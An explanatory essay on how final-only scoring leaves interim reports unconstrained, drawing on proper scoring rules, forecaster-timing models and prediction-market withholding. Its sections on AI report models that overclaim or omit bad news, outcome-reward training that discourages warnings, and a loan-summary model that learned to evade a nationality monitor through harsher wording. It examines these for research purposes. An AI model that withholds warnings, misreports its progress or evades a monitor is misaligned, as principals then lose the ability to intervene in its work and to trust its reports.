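# Incentives to report early and honestly when only the final report is scored

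## Why scoring the final report leaves earlier reports unconstrained

Under final-only scoring, an agent's reward depends on its last report or on how its task turns out, and not on any earlier report. The agent may be an employee, a contractor, a professional forecaster or an AI system. The principal is the person or organisation that sets the task, receives the reports and pays or trains the agent. Final-only scoring is attractive because a finished result is often easier to check than progress towards it.

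During a long task, the agent usually learns things the principal would want to know, such as that a test has failed or that a deadline is starting to look out of reach. A principal who hears of a problem in time can stop the task or send help. Any statement the agent makes about its confidence, progress or problems before the task ends is an interim report. An agent that has relevant information and does not report it is withholding, whether it stays silent or repeats an outdated report. The tools for working out when withholding benefits the agent come from the simpler problem of rewarding a single honest forecast.

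### Paying for a single forecast

Suppose the principal asks the agent for the probability that a task will succeed. Let p be the probability the agent believes, r the probability it reports, and Y the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A scoring rule fixes in advance what the agent receives for each combination of report and outcome.

Some plausible scoring rules don't reward honesty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers a rule that pays a weather forecaster the probability she gave to the weather that actually occurs. Suppose she believes the probabilities are 70% for sun, 20% for cloud and 10% for rain. If she reports these, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she reports that sun is certain, her expected payment rises to 0.7, so she has an incentive to exaggerate.

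Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to 1950, when Brier looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability r and the outcome Y, (r − Y)². Lower scores are better, so the score written as a reward is 1 − (r − Y)².

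A few lines of algebra show that this reward favours the truth. With probability p the task succeeds and the agent receives 1 − (1 − r)². Otherwise it receives 1 − r². The expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]

= 1 − p + 2pr − r²

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcome, and the report does not affect it. The report matters only through (r − p)², which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the single best one. A misstatement raises the expected penalty by the square of its size, so shading a belief by 0.1 adds 0.01 and shading it by 0.4 adds 0.16.

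The logarithmic rule, which Waghmare and Ziegel credit to Good (1952), gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent assigned to what happened. An agent that believes an event has probability p and reports r expects a reward of p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r). The slope in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p, so this rule is strictly proper too. The two rules differ mainly at extreme reports, where a Brier penalty never exceeds 1 but the logarithmic penalty is infinite if an agent reports that an event is impossible and it happens.

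Both proofs assume that the agent is risk-neutral and cares only about her expected score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows that a risk-averse agent may misreport. Its example pays 100 times the Brier reward to an analyst who believes that a project has a 0.75 chance of success. Reporting 0.75 earns her 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 earns her 75 either way, so a sufficiently cautious analyst reports 0.5. The proofs also assume that the agent has no interest in what the principal does with the report. For interim reports, this assumption is usually less plausible than risk neutrality.

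### When only the last report earns anything

Now suppose the agent makes a series of reports, r1, r2, ..., rT, and the principal scores only rT. The agent's pay is then a function of rT and Y alone.

When only the final report is scored, every plan for the earlier reports has the same expected pay, as long as those reports do not change the outcome or what the agent can say at the end. The agent could state its true belief each time, repeat its first number or pick numbers at random. A strictly proper rule still makes the agent's true belief the only optimal final report, rT. For each earlier report, the agent in effect faces a rule that pays zero whatever it says. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* points out that many authors would call such a rule proper, though not strictly proper, because the truth does as well as any other report. Honest earlier reports are therefore optimal, but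 so are useless ones. The same holds if the principal ignores reports altogether and pays for success.

An indifferent agent may well be honest out of habit. But it has no incentive to outweigh even a small disadvantage of speaking, and speaking has several.

One reason an agent may not report early is the work involved. Writing a report takes time, and a warning tends to bring questions and further checks. The agent may also have to investigate before it has anything definite to say. Liu and Saona stress that a rule can make truthful reporting optimal and still pay too little to cover the research behind the report, and an interim report that is unpaid covers none of that research.

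An agent may also misreport out of embarrassment, since the fault may be its own. In *Identification of misreported beliefs*, Tsakas (2021) lists self-image among the reasons people misreport their beliefs even when paid for accuracy. His example is the common finding that most people rate themselves as better drivers than average. The answers alone do not show whether a person believes this or only says it.

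The most serious problem comes from how the principal responds to a report. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if the chance of rain is below some threshold, and will otherwise rent a banquet hall. The local forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Unless the mayor compensates her for the lost business, she gains by overstating the chance of rain whenever her true estimate is below the threshold. An agent in the middle of a task often has a similar incentive to misreport, because a pessimistic report can end the task and the agent's pay.

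Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse this conflict in general and apply the results to two cases, one of which is the oversight of AI agents. In their model, an agent's report affects both its payment for accuracy and its chance of getting approval for what it wants to do. They prove that wherever perfect screening is possible, the best approval rule for the principal gives some agents a reason to overstate their chances of success. The payment for accuracy limits how much they overstate. Scoring only the final report removes that payment from interim reports, but agents still benefit from approval.

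### A ten-step task

In a simple example, an agent works through a ten-step task. At step 3, a fault appears with probability 0.4, and the agent sees whether it has. The task succeeds with probability 0.25 if the fault appears and 0.9 if it doesn't. At the start, the probability of success is therefore 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64.

The principal pays 1 for success and nothing otherwise, and stops the task if the agent reports a 0.25 chance of success. An agent that has seen the fault therefore receives nothing if it reports it, but can expect 0.25 if it keeps quiet and carries on. Because the fault turns up four times in ten, a policy of always reporting it lowers the agent's expected pay at the start of the task from 0.64 to 0.54.

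The agent loses by giving the warning only because the principal then stops the task. If the principal instead sent help that raised the chance of success to 0.6, and still paid 1 for success, the agent would gain 0.35 by giving the warning. A principal who needs to be able to stop the task has to make up the agent's loss, for instance by paying for the warning or by scoring every report.

The principal loses information when the agent keeps quiet, and the Brier score measures how much. If the agent says nothing after step 3, the principal is left with the starting figure of 0.64. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats a written peer review with no information on some point as a report of the prior probability. The table gives the expected squared error of the latest report after step 3 for three ways of reporting.

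| What the agent reports after step 3 | With the fault | Without the fault | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its true belief (0.25 or 0.9) | 0.188 | 0.090 | 0.129 |
| 0.64 in every case | 0.340 | 0.158 | 0.230 |
| 0.9 without the fault, 0.64 with it | 0.340 | 0.090 | 0.190 |

Honest reporting cuts the average error from 0.230 to 0.129. The last row shows the pattern to expect from an agent that shares good news freely and holds back bad news. Its reports lose most of their accuracy in the cases where the principal would want to act.

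The agent that always says 0.64 is perfectly calibrated, since over many such tasks 64% succeed. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a standard decomposition that explains how it can still score badly. The expected score is a miscalibration term, minus a discrimination term (how well the forecasts separate likely successes from likely failures), plus a term for the uncertainty of the outcome. Here the uncertainty term is 0.230 for every agent. The discrimination term is 0.101 for the honest agent and zero for the constant one. A principal who checked only whether stated probabilities matched observed frequencies would find no fault with either.

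### Why a report may be missing

Suppose the fault surfaced at step 3, but the principal heard nothing and the task failed. Strategic withholding is one explanation. It requires that the agent recognised the fault, had a duty to report it, could report it, and kept quiet because silence served some goal. If any of these conditions fails, the missing report has a different cause and needs a different remedy.

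The agent may not have known about the problem, even if it had the evidence. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a model received a file containing a proof with a defective step and was asked to sign off on it. In the runs where the model certified the proof, it restated the step in its correct textbook form and so had no defect to report. The model probably recognised a familiar argument and did not check the version in the file. A larger reward for warnings would not help such an agent unless it also led the agent to check more carefully.

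An agent may also leave information out of its reports because nobody asked for it. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares coding agents' answers to direct questions about the state of a task with what a reader can recover from their reports. Across 37 tasks, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, while their accumulated reports supported correct answers to only 52.0%. That gap is large for a supervisor who reads only the reports, but it is weak evidence of concealment because the agents usually gave the information when asked. Studies of midway reporting can avoid this ambiguity by deciding beforehand when a report is due, as Wang, Wang and Wu do in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) before they count a report as omitted, malformed or wrong.

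An agent may also hold information that it cannot put into words. With a language model, researchers can look for such information by training a small classifier, or probe, to read the model's internal activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes recover well-calibrated confidence from a forecasting model whose stated probabilities are overconfident. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) similarly concludes that, for the models and task it studies, stated confidence acts as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible and does not track errors in the reasoning that led to it. In such cases the information exists somewhere in the system, but it is doubtful that the model could have reported it on request.

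These causes are hard to separate from the outside. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes admitting failure as a series of steps, from checking the answer to completing the admission, any of which can fail. In its experiments on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, models nearly always reached a point where they could have begun a report, but how often they then admitted failure varied widely. Telling the model that its previous attempt was wrong did not make it report more consistently. Supplying the opening words of a report had a larger effect. The experiment does not show whether a silent model had missed its error or had noticed it and not reported it.

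Calling an omission strategic therefore requires positive evidence. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask for signs that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose its output on that basis. A model that conceals doubt in order to appear reliable meets this standard, but one that merely fails to flag a gap in its knowledge does not. Only 18% of the 50 benchmarks they surveyed test omission, which they attribute to the need to specify first what the model should have said.

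### Training an AI system on outcomes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training AI systems, has much the same structure as final-only scoring. A model attempts the same task several times, a program checks each result, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is a well-known early example. Its developers rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero for a correct final answer and for following a prescribed format, but did not score the content of the reasoning before the answer.

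*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) describes the usual way to calculate an attempt's advantage, the weight it carries in training. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 or 0, and its advantage is that reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of six attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.41 and each failure about −0.71. Suppose two of the failures hit the fault in the ten-step task, and the model gave a clear warning at step 3 in one and said nothing in the other. Both get −0.71. If all six attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, as *Tev* (2026) notes. *ProCredit* (2026) criticizes outcome rewards more generally for reducing an entire attempt to one number.

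The indifference argument also applies to training. If a warning doesn't affect anything that follows, training on average neither encourages nor discourages it. But if a warning ends the attempt and the attempt then counts as a failure, training discourages the warning, for the same reason that the paid agent loses 0.25.

Two experiments fit the weaker claim that such training leaves unscored statements unconstrained. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) asked a small language model to state its confidence at each step of a simulated shopping task. The quality of that confidence was measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing. AUROC was 0.502 before training and 0.559 after training that did not reward the quality of the confidence. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee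 Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 40 reasoning tasks and tested whether a second model could recover the answer from the written reasoning alone. This became harder after training on 17 of the tasks, although training generally improved accuracy. Neither result suggests concealment. The shopping agent may have been unable to predict whether it would succeed, and Yu and colleagues suggest that many of their tasks do not need written reasoning.

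An employee can read a contract and plan around it, but training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to accompany reward, so a model can acquire a habit of silence without any belief about how the principal would respond to the truth. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. A simple reflex to write more harshly about some nationalities would produce the same summaries as a plan to deceive, and Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely in so narrow a setting. To tell the two apart, they recommend changing what the model believes about its situation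 and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match.

Broader research on AI deception has not yet resolved this ambiguity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews seven evaluations of strategic deception. Most found some evidence of it, but none adequately separated strategic reasoning from learned chat patterns.

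## When a single forecaster gains by waiting

A principal who pays for one report can let the forecaster choose when to make it. Whether a forecaster who knows something useful gains by reporting it immediately depends on what she is paid for, whether she can revise her forecast later, and whether the principal already knows how good a forecaster she is.

### One prediction, at a time of her choosing

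*When should an expert make a prediction?* (Azar, Ban and Mansour, 2016) studies a forecaster who knows more than the public about a number that everyone will learn on a fixed date, such as the price of a commodity on the day of delivery. A public forecast, such as the futures price, moves towards the true value as the date approaches. The forecaster may make one prediction at any time before that date. Her reward is the logarithmic score of her prediction minus that of the public forecast just before it, calculated with probability densities instead of probabilities. Rules that reward improvement over the previous public forecast are called market scoring rules. This one is proper, so she predicts honestly and only has to decide when to predict.

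In the model, t is the number of periods left. The public forecast x_t equals the true value plus t independent errors, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The public learns one error each period, so the variance of its forecast falls by 1 each period and reaches zero at the end. The forecaster already knows part of every error. Her quality q, between 0 and 1, is the share of the variance that she knows, so her own forecast y_t has an error variance of (1 − q)t. With q = 0 she knows only what the public knows, and with q = 1 she knows the true value from the start. The public also knows q and adopts her forecast as soon as she announces it.

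If she speaks with t periods left, her expected reward is

(y_t − x_t)² / 2t − ½[q + log(1 − q)].

The second part rewards her for being more certain than the public. It is positive for any q between 0 and 1 and is the same whenever she speaks, so only the first part matters for timing. If her forecast equals the public one, the first part is zero, so she loses nothing by waiting a period. By then the two forecasts will almost certainly differ.

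The forecaster's expected reward is ½ log[1/(1 − q)] at any date fixed in advance, or about 0.35 when q = 0.5. The gap between her forecast and the public's has variance qt, so it tends to shrink as the public catches up. But the formula also divides by t, because a correction of a given size earns more when the public is more certain, and on average the two effects cancel. She therefore loses nothing on average by waiting, and she can pick a moment when the gap is unusually large.

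Azar and colleagues prove that her best policy is to speak the first time that

(y_t − x_t)² ≥ qθ²(t),

where θ(t) depends only on the time left. The thresholds come from working backwards. In the last period θ is zero, so a forecaster who has not yet spoken always does. With two periods left and a gap of g, speaking now earns g²/4 from the part of the reward that depends on timing. If she waits, the gap in the last period will have mean g/2 and variance q/2, which is worth g²/8 + q/4 on average. She should speak if g² is at least 2q. A forecaster with q = 0.5 therefore speaks at a gap of 1, while one with q = 0.8 holds out for about 1.26.

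In this model, forecasters of every quality q above zero wait equally long on average, because the threshold and the typical gap both grow with the square root of q. Azar and colleagues conclude that better forecasters tend to wait longer, but this is true only for a gap of a given size.

With more time left, she should wait even when the gap is larger than usual and she expects it to become less valuable. If it does shrink, she can still expect to collect close to the average reward later, and her possible gain has no limit. With ten million periods left, the computed threshold is about 2.5 times the typical gap. The benefit of waiting this way grows very slowly, roughly as q log log T over T periods, and log log of ten million is only 2.8.

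A principal who pays this way gets an honest report but may get it late. Azar and colleagues suspect the forecaster usually stays silent for most of the available time, but leave the average delay as an open problem. She waits because she can sell her information only once and the rule does not discount late predictions. A large gap in either direction makes her speak, so she has no particular wish to hide bad news.

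### Paying for every revision

*The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (Ban, Azar and Mansour, 2017) keeps the same model but lets the forecaster revise her prediction. Her reward is the sum of each prediction's improvement over the public forecast at the time she makes it. She therefore no longer needs to save her only prediction for a better moment.

She might, however, mislead the public first and collect a reward for correcting it afterwards. Ban and colleagues prove that this does not pay. Suppose she misstates her forecast with T periods left and corrects it with t periods left. The misstatement lowers her expected reward for the first prediction, and the correction wins back only a fraction of the loss:

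1 / [q + (1 − q)T/t].

This fraction is below 1 for any q below 1, because new public information partly corrects the error before she can be paid for correcting it. With q = 0.5 and ten periods left, she recovers two thirds of the loss if she waits until five periods are left, and about 95% if she corrects herself in the next period. So when revisions are frequent, the reward for honesty is small, and a modest outside benefit from misleading the public could outweigh it.

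The best policy is to predict truthfully at every permitted opportunity. A revision with t periods left is worth about q/(2t), and these amounts add up to roughly ½q log T over a horizon of T periods. With q = 0.5 and 1,000 periods, the exact formula gives a total of about 2.0, compared with 0.35 for a single prediction on a preset date. The principal pays more but hears each piece of news as it arrives.

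The result depends on how information arrives. Ban and colleagues give a counterexample in which every signal is off by the same amount, either too high or too low. If the true value is 100 and the error is 5, each signal is 105 or 95, and anyone who sees one of each can average them to get exactly 100. The forecaster receives a signal, then the public does, then the forecaster receives another. If she reveals her first signal, the public has a 50% chance of working out the answer before she can speak again. If she conceals it, she has a 75% chance of being able to announce the exact answer herself. She should therefore not tell the truth at first, whichever scoring rule the principal uses.

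Signals in the main model do not combine in this way. Its errors are normally distributed with variances that everyone knows, so a false forecast can shift the public's estimate but not its certainty. A false forecast of success or failure distorts both, because an outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Ban and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for such forecasts. This is a serious limit for interim reports, since the principal often simply wants to know whether a task will succeed.

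The proof also requires that the forecaster's opportunities to speak do not depend on what she says. If she could speak again only after departing far enough from the public forecast, she might exaggerate to earn another turn. A principal who stops a task after a pessimistic report breaks the same condition, because the report ends the series of paid predictions. Finally, the proof assumes a single forecaster. Neither honesty nor promptness is guaranteed when there are other informed traders in the market.

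### When reports reveal who is competent

Both models assume that everyone knows the forecaster's quality. In practice, a principal often uses reports to judge it, so a forecaster who cares about her reputation must consider how changing her mind will look. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) describes a model by Li (2007) in which an expert receives two signals. When the second conflicts with the first, the more able expert follows the new evidence, while the less able one sometimes repeats her first report, which leaves the principal with outdated information.

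In *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, Smirnov and Starkov (2026) model an analyst who chooses when to predict which of two outcomes will occur. The analyst knows whether she is an expert, who may learn the outcome at some random time, or a quack, who never learns anything. She can make at most one report. Her reputation is the probability that observers assign to her being an expert, and she benefits from it both before and after the outcome is known. They look for equilibria in which experts report the truth as soon as they learn it and otherwise say nothing.

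Quacks have to copy everything that experts do. If only experts reported in the first period, a report in that period would prove competence, so every quack would make one. In equilibrium, a quack must therefore be indifferent between reporting early, reporting late and staying silent, while an expert who knows the answer must prefer to report immediately. Both would have the same reputation until the outcome is known, but the expert is sure to be right and the quack is guessing. Only a larger reward for being right early than for being right late can make the expert report immediately while leaving the quack indifferent.

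If that larger reward were the only effect of reporting early, quacks would all do it. An early report must therefore leave the analyst, in the meantime, with a lower reputation than an analyst who stays silent. Because reputation is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value, it must fall when the analyst reports and rise when the analyst stays silent.

In a numerical example of the two-period model, half of all analysts are experts, an expert who does not yet know the outcome has a 50% chance of learning it in each period, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The analyst's payoff is the square of the odds that she is an expert. Her reputation starts at 0.5 and then changes as follows.

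| What the analyst does | Reputation before the outcome is known | Reputation if right | Reputation if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in period 1 | 0.488 | 0.656 | 0 |
| Reports in period 2 | 0.473 | 0.642 | 0 |
| Never reports | 0.560 | Still 0.560 | Still 0.560 |

Early reports are more credible in this model because quacks make up a larger share of those who report late. Smirnov and Starkov point to studies of company earnings forecasts in which earlier forecasts were also more informative. Researchers usually explain this by herding, where later analysts can copy earlier ones, but the model produces the same pattern with a single analyst.

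Quacks will take this gamble only if a top reputation is worth a great deal. If the payoff after the outcome is known rises less than in proportion to the odds of being an expert, no equilibrium of this kind has reports on more than one date. This is the case for an analyst whose pay is proportional to the probability that she is competent. Smirnov and Starkov argue that many expert markets reward their stars disproportionately, citing the pay premium of "All-Star" financial analysts. The model is less persuasive for an employee on an ordinary salary scale.

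The model also implies that adding later reporting dates makes the reports on all dates at least as informative as before, because quacks spread their guesses over more dates. Adding earlier dates, however, can make the later reports less informative.

### Early release invites scrutiny

Sometimes other people can check a report once it is public. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models a sender who wants an audience to think well of her at a fixed deadline. Her information is either good, meaning it will hold up, or bad. She can first release it at a random time, and she may choose to wait. Releasing it starts a public investigation that reveals more the longer it runs. An early release signals that she has nothing to fear, but it also gives the investigation more time to expose bad information.

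If good and bad senders released at the same times, an early release would earn no extra trust, and bad senders would avoid scrutiny by never releasing. Good senders must therefore release earlier than bad senders in equilibrium. In the equilibrium that Gratton and colleagues focus on, good senders release as soon as they can, while bad senders wait and sometimes never release.

Suppose the audience assigns a probability of 0.4 to the sender being good if she never releases anything, and a bad sender who releases on some earlier date has a 50% chance of being exposed before the deadline. The bad sender is indifferent between releasing then and staying silent only if the release immediately raises the audience's belief to about 0.67. If the information then survives to the deadline, the belief rises to 0.8, so her expected reputation from releasing is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the same as from silence.

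Silence lowers a sender's reputation in this model but raises an analyst's in Smirnov and Starkov's. The difference comes largely from how the payoff depends on reputation. In Gratton and colleagues' basic model, the sender's payoff equals the audience's belief at the deadline, so she has no special reason to gamble and will accept scrutiny only in return for more trust. Smirnov and Starkov find the same in an example with a single reporting date and a payoff proportional to the probability of competence, where a report has to raise the analyst's reputation. To interpret silence, a principal therefore needs to know how the agent benefits from reputation.

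Gratton and colleagues test their prediction on scandals in the first terms of five US presidents, from Jimmy Carter to George W. Bush. They classed a scandal as real if later evidence confirmed wrongdoing by the president or people close to him, and as fake if the accused were cleared or won a libel case. Most of the fake scandals first appeared in the last quarter before the election, while the real ones were spread across the term. But there were only 15 scandals, and the difference in timing was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.114). The difference was clearer in the last 60 weeks before the election (p = 0.003), but that result is based on only ten scandals.

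Their other data set covers companies that first sold shares to the US public between 1983 and 2016. Investors can study a company's prospectus between the announcement of the sale and the first day of trading, so companies with poor prospects should prefer a short gap. Gratton and colleagues classed companies by whether their shares later beat the market, measured over three years (529 companies) and over five (403 companies). On both measures, companies whose shares did worse had tended to choose shorter gaps, and the difference in timing was statistically significant. The model also predicts that the ratio of good to bad companies rises steadily with the length of the gap. The five-year data were consistent with this (p = 0.361), but the three-year data were not.

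These results show an association between weak information and late release, but Gratton and colleagues acknowledge that strategy may not be the cause. A weak company might instead have had less time before it needed the money.

### Choosing one date for the test

*Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) shows that scoring a whole series of reports can fail to identify good forecasters, even though the timing of reports carries so much information. In the paper's model, a principal is deciding whether to hire a forecaster and cannot pay for individual reports. The forecaster receives a noisy signal about a yes-or-no outcome in each period, and a good forecaster's signals are more accurate. Both good and bad forecasters want the job. Deb and colleagues look for the best deterministic test, in which the reports and the outcome alone determine whether the forecaster is hired.

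In the best such test, the principal asks the forecaster for one prediction on a well-chosen date, hires her if it proves correct, and ignores everything else she says. Suppose a good forecaster's signals are right 80% of the time and a bad one's 60%, and each predicts the outcome that most of her signals so far have favored.

| Signals received before the prediction | Good forecaster is right | Bad forecaster is right | Difference |
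|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.648 | 0.248 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.683 | 0.260 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.710 | 0.256 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.733 | 0.247 |

The test best separates the good forecaster from the bad one after about five signals. After that, the bad forecaster starts to catch up, and with enough signals both would know the answer. Deb and colleagues compare this to an exam with one hard true-or-false question, where students guess if they have too little time and all get it right if they have too much.

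Scoring more reports can make the test worse. Suppose the principal asks for a report of each of the first three signals and hires only a forecaster whose reports all match the outcome. If forecasters were honest, a good one would pass with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and a bad one with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The difference would be 0.296, compared with 0.248 for a single prediction after three signals. But a forecaster who changes her report can no longer pass, so she will repeat her first report whatever she learns later, and the principal's second and third reports will be outdated. She then passes whenever her first signal was right, which reduces the difference to 0.200.

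The general argument is similar and starts with the last report that could affect the decision. If some answer would get the forecaster hired whatever the outcome, she would always give it, and she would avoid any answer that would never get her hired. The remaining answers get her hired only if the outcome is yes or only if it is no, so choosing between them amounts to making a yes-or-no prediction. Asking how confident she is does not help either, because she would state whichever figure gave her the best chance of being hired.

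This conclusion depends on the principal having few options. Randomizing the hiring decision can help. With three periods, the principal could hire a forecaster for certain if she predicts correctly after two signals, but with probability 5/6 if she waits for the third signal and then predicts correctly. Forecasters with two matching signals speak early, those with conflicting signals wait, and the difference between good and bad forecasters rises from 0.248 to 0.253. A richer test can also be worthwhile when there are more than two possible outcomes. Payments help far more, because the principal can require forecasters to bet on the first signal, on terms that let a good forecaster break even and make a bad one lose money.

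The principal in this model uses the forecasts only to find out who is competent. A principal who might intervene in a task also needs informative reports on the dates that don't count toward hiring, and the best hiring test gives the forecaster no incentive to provide them. Deb and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which the forecaster answers at random on every date except the one that counts.

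## Withholding information from other forecasters

In the model of Ban, Azar and Mansour, a lone forecaster reports promptly if she is paid for each revision according to how much it improves on the public forecast. When several forecasters compete for the same payments, reporting early also gives rivals information they can use, so a forecaster may earn more by staying silent or lying. Most research on this problem concerns prediction markets, in which people bet on an event and the market price serves as their joint forecast. For example, a company might have its employees bet on whether a product will launch on time.

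### How a market scoring rule pays

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, analyse prediction markets that use a market scoring rule, the same kind of reward for improvement that the lone forecaster received. The economist Robin Hanson devised it. The market opens with a public forecast r0, and participants take turns to replace it with their own. Someone who changes the forecast from r(t−1) to r(t) receives, once the outcome Y is known,

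S(r(t), Y) − S(r(t−1), Y),

where S is a proper scoring rule. In effect, each participant collects the score of her own forecast and pays the previous forecaster the score of his. These payments cancel along the chain, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the last forecast and the opening one.

Under the base-2 logarithmic rule, moving the forecast from 0.5 to 1 earns 1 if the event happens. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.68 if the event happens and loses 1.32 if it doesn't. A participant who believes the probability is 0.8 therefore expects to earn 0.278 by reporting it.

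A forecaster's report has no effect on the amount she pays the previous forecaster. If she has only one turn, or ignores later turns, she faces an ordinary proper scoring rule and should tell the truth. But if she'll have another turn, her report now may influence other people's forecasts in between, and her next payment depends on how much she can improve on those forecasts.

### Alice, Bob, then Alice again

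In the simplest case, Alice reports, Bob reports, and Alice reports again before the outcome is known. Each is honest on their last turn. If Alice can work out Bob's information from his report, her final forecast combines everything the two of them know.

The sum of their expected payments is then fixed, because it depends only on the opening and final forecasts. Alice's first report affects only how they divide it. Ban (2018) proves in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* that Alice maximises her own expected payment by choosing the first report that minimises Bob's.

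Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a fair random bit, 0 or 1, and an event happens if the bits differ (the XOR function). Knowing only one bit doesn't help anyone predict the event. If Alice announces her bit first, the right forecast is still 0.5 and she earns nothing. Bob then knows both bits, so he can announce the outcome with certainty and earn 1. If Alice waits for Bob to announce his bit, she earns the 1 instead.

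In this example Alice and Bob have to announce their bits directly, because each would honestly report a probability of 0.5 and neither would learn anything from the other's forecast. If the bits are slightly biased, so that each has a 60% chance of being 1, an honest forecast reveals the bit, because someone holding a 1 reports 0.4 and someone holding a 0 reports 0.6. An honest first report then earns Alice 0.028 on average and leaves 0.971 for Bob. If she says nothing on her first turn, she gets 0.971 and Bob gets 0.028.

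Alice could earn even more by lying if Bob trusted her. Suppose she holds a 1 and first reports 0.6, as if she held a 0. The lie reduces what she earns on that report by 0.117. Bob then announces the wrong outcome with certainty, and under the logarithmic rule Alice earns an unlimited amount by correcting him. A sensible Bob would therefore not take her first report at face value. Honest early reporting is not an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own).

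*Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* (Chen, Reeves and colleagues) defines bluffing as betting against one's own information to profit later from other people's mistakes, and strategic reticence as delaying, abstaining or moving the forecast only part of the way towards one's belief. In the paper's example of bluffing, Alice and Bob each flip a coin and forecast whether both coins landed heads. Alice's first report must be either honest or the one she would make if she had flipped heads.

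With fair coins, in equilibrium Alice pretends to have heads one time in three when she has tails. If Bob has heads and Alice appears to have heads too, he raises the forecast to 0.75 instead of 1. His caution limits what Alice can gain by misleading him, and she expects 0.415 whether she bluffs or not. The equilibrium depends on the restriction to two kinds of report. If Alice could also leave the forecast unchanged, and Bob inferred nothing from that, she could expect 0.5.

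A forecaster who never lies can still do better by withholding a signal than by reporting it early. Ban points out that the earlier counterexample to prompt reporting, in which every signal is too high or too low by the same amount, is a case of this three-turn game, with the public taking Bob's turn. Alice has a 75% chance of being the first to announce the exact answer if she conceals her first signal. Revealing it lowers her chance to 25%, because she can then be first only if the public's signal matches her first signal and her second signal differs.

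### When speaking first pays

Forecasters benefit from reporting early and honestly when their signals are conditionally independent given the outcome they are forecasting. Chen and colleagues give the example of a market on whether a manufacturer used good or poor materials for a batch of products. An item has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials are good and a 10% chance if they are poor. Each owner knows only whether their own item broke. For someone who already knew the quality of the materials, learning that one item broke would not help to predict whether another did. Anyone else should treat a breakage as evidence of poor materials and think other breakages more likely.

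Under the logarithmic rule, Bob's expected payment equals the uncertainty that remains about his signal after Alice's report, minus an amount she can't affect. The more she reveals, the easier it is to predict Bob's signal, and the less he earns for reporting it. Chen and colleagues prove that when signals are conditionally independent, the only equilibrium is for everyone to report honestly on their first turn. For example, suppose an event has even odds, and Alice and Bob each have a conditionally independent signal that is right 80% of the time. Alice earns 0.278 on average if she reports honestly at once, but 0.182 if she waits until Bob has reported.

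The result reverses when the signals are independent of each other but jointly determine the outcome, as with the two bits. Votes in an election are arguably another example. Alice's vote doesn't help to predict Bob's, so revealing it doesn't make his information less valuable. Chen and colleagues prove that in this case honest early reporting is not an equilibrium if anyone has more than one turn. If the number of turns is unlimited, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of reports, because whoever was supposed to reveal the second-to-last piece would prefer to mislead the last person and correct the forecast later.

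Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, study games with a limited number of turns. They rank the participants by when they take their last turn. In every equilibrium, each participant reveals nothing until the one before her in this ranking has taken her last turn. In the three-turn game, Alice's first report therefore reveals nothing about her signal.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol speak in that order, then again in the same order. Alice may reveal her information at any time, but Bob withholds his until Alice's second turn is over, and Carol withholds hers until Bob's second turn is over. After four of the six turns, the public forecast contains at most Alice's information, although all three have had a chance to speak. In one of the equilibria, all three wait until their last turn to reveal what they know.

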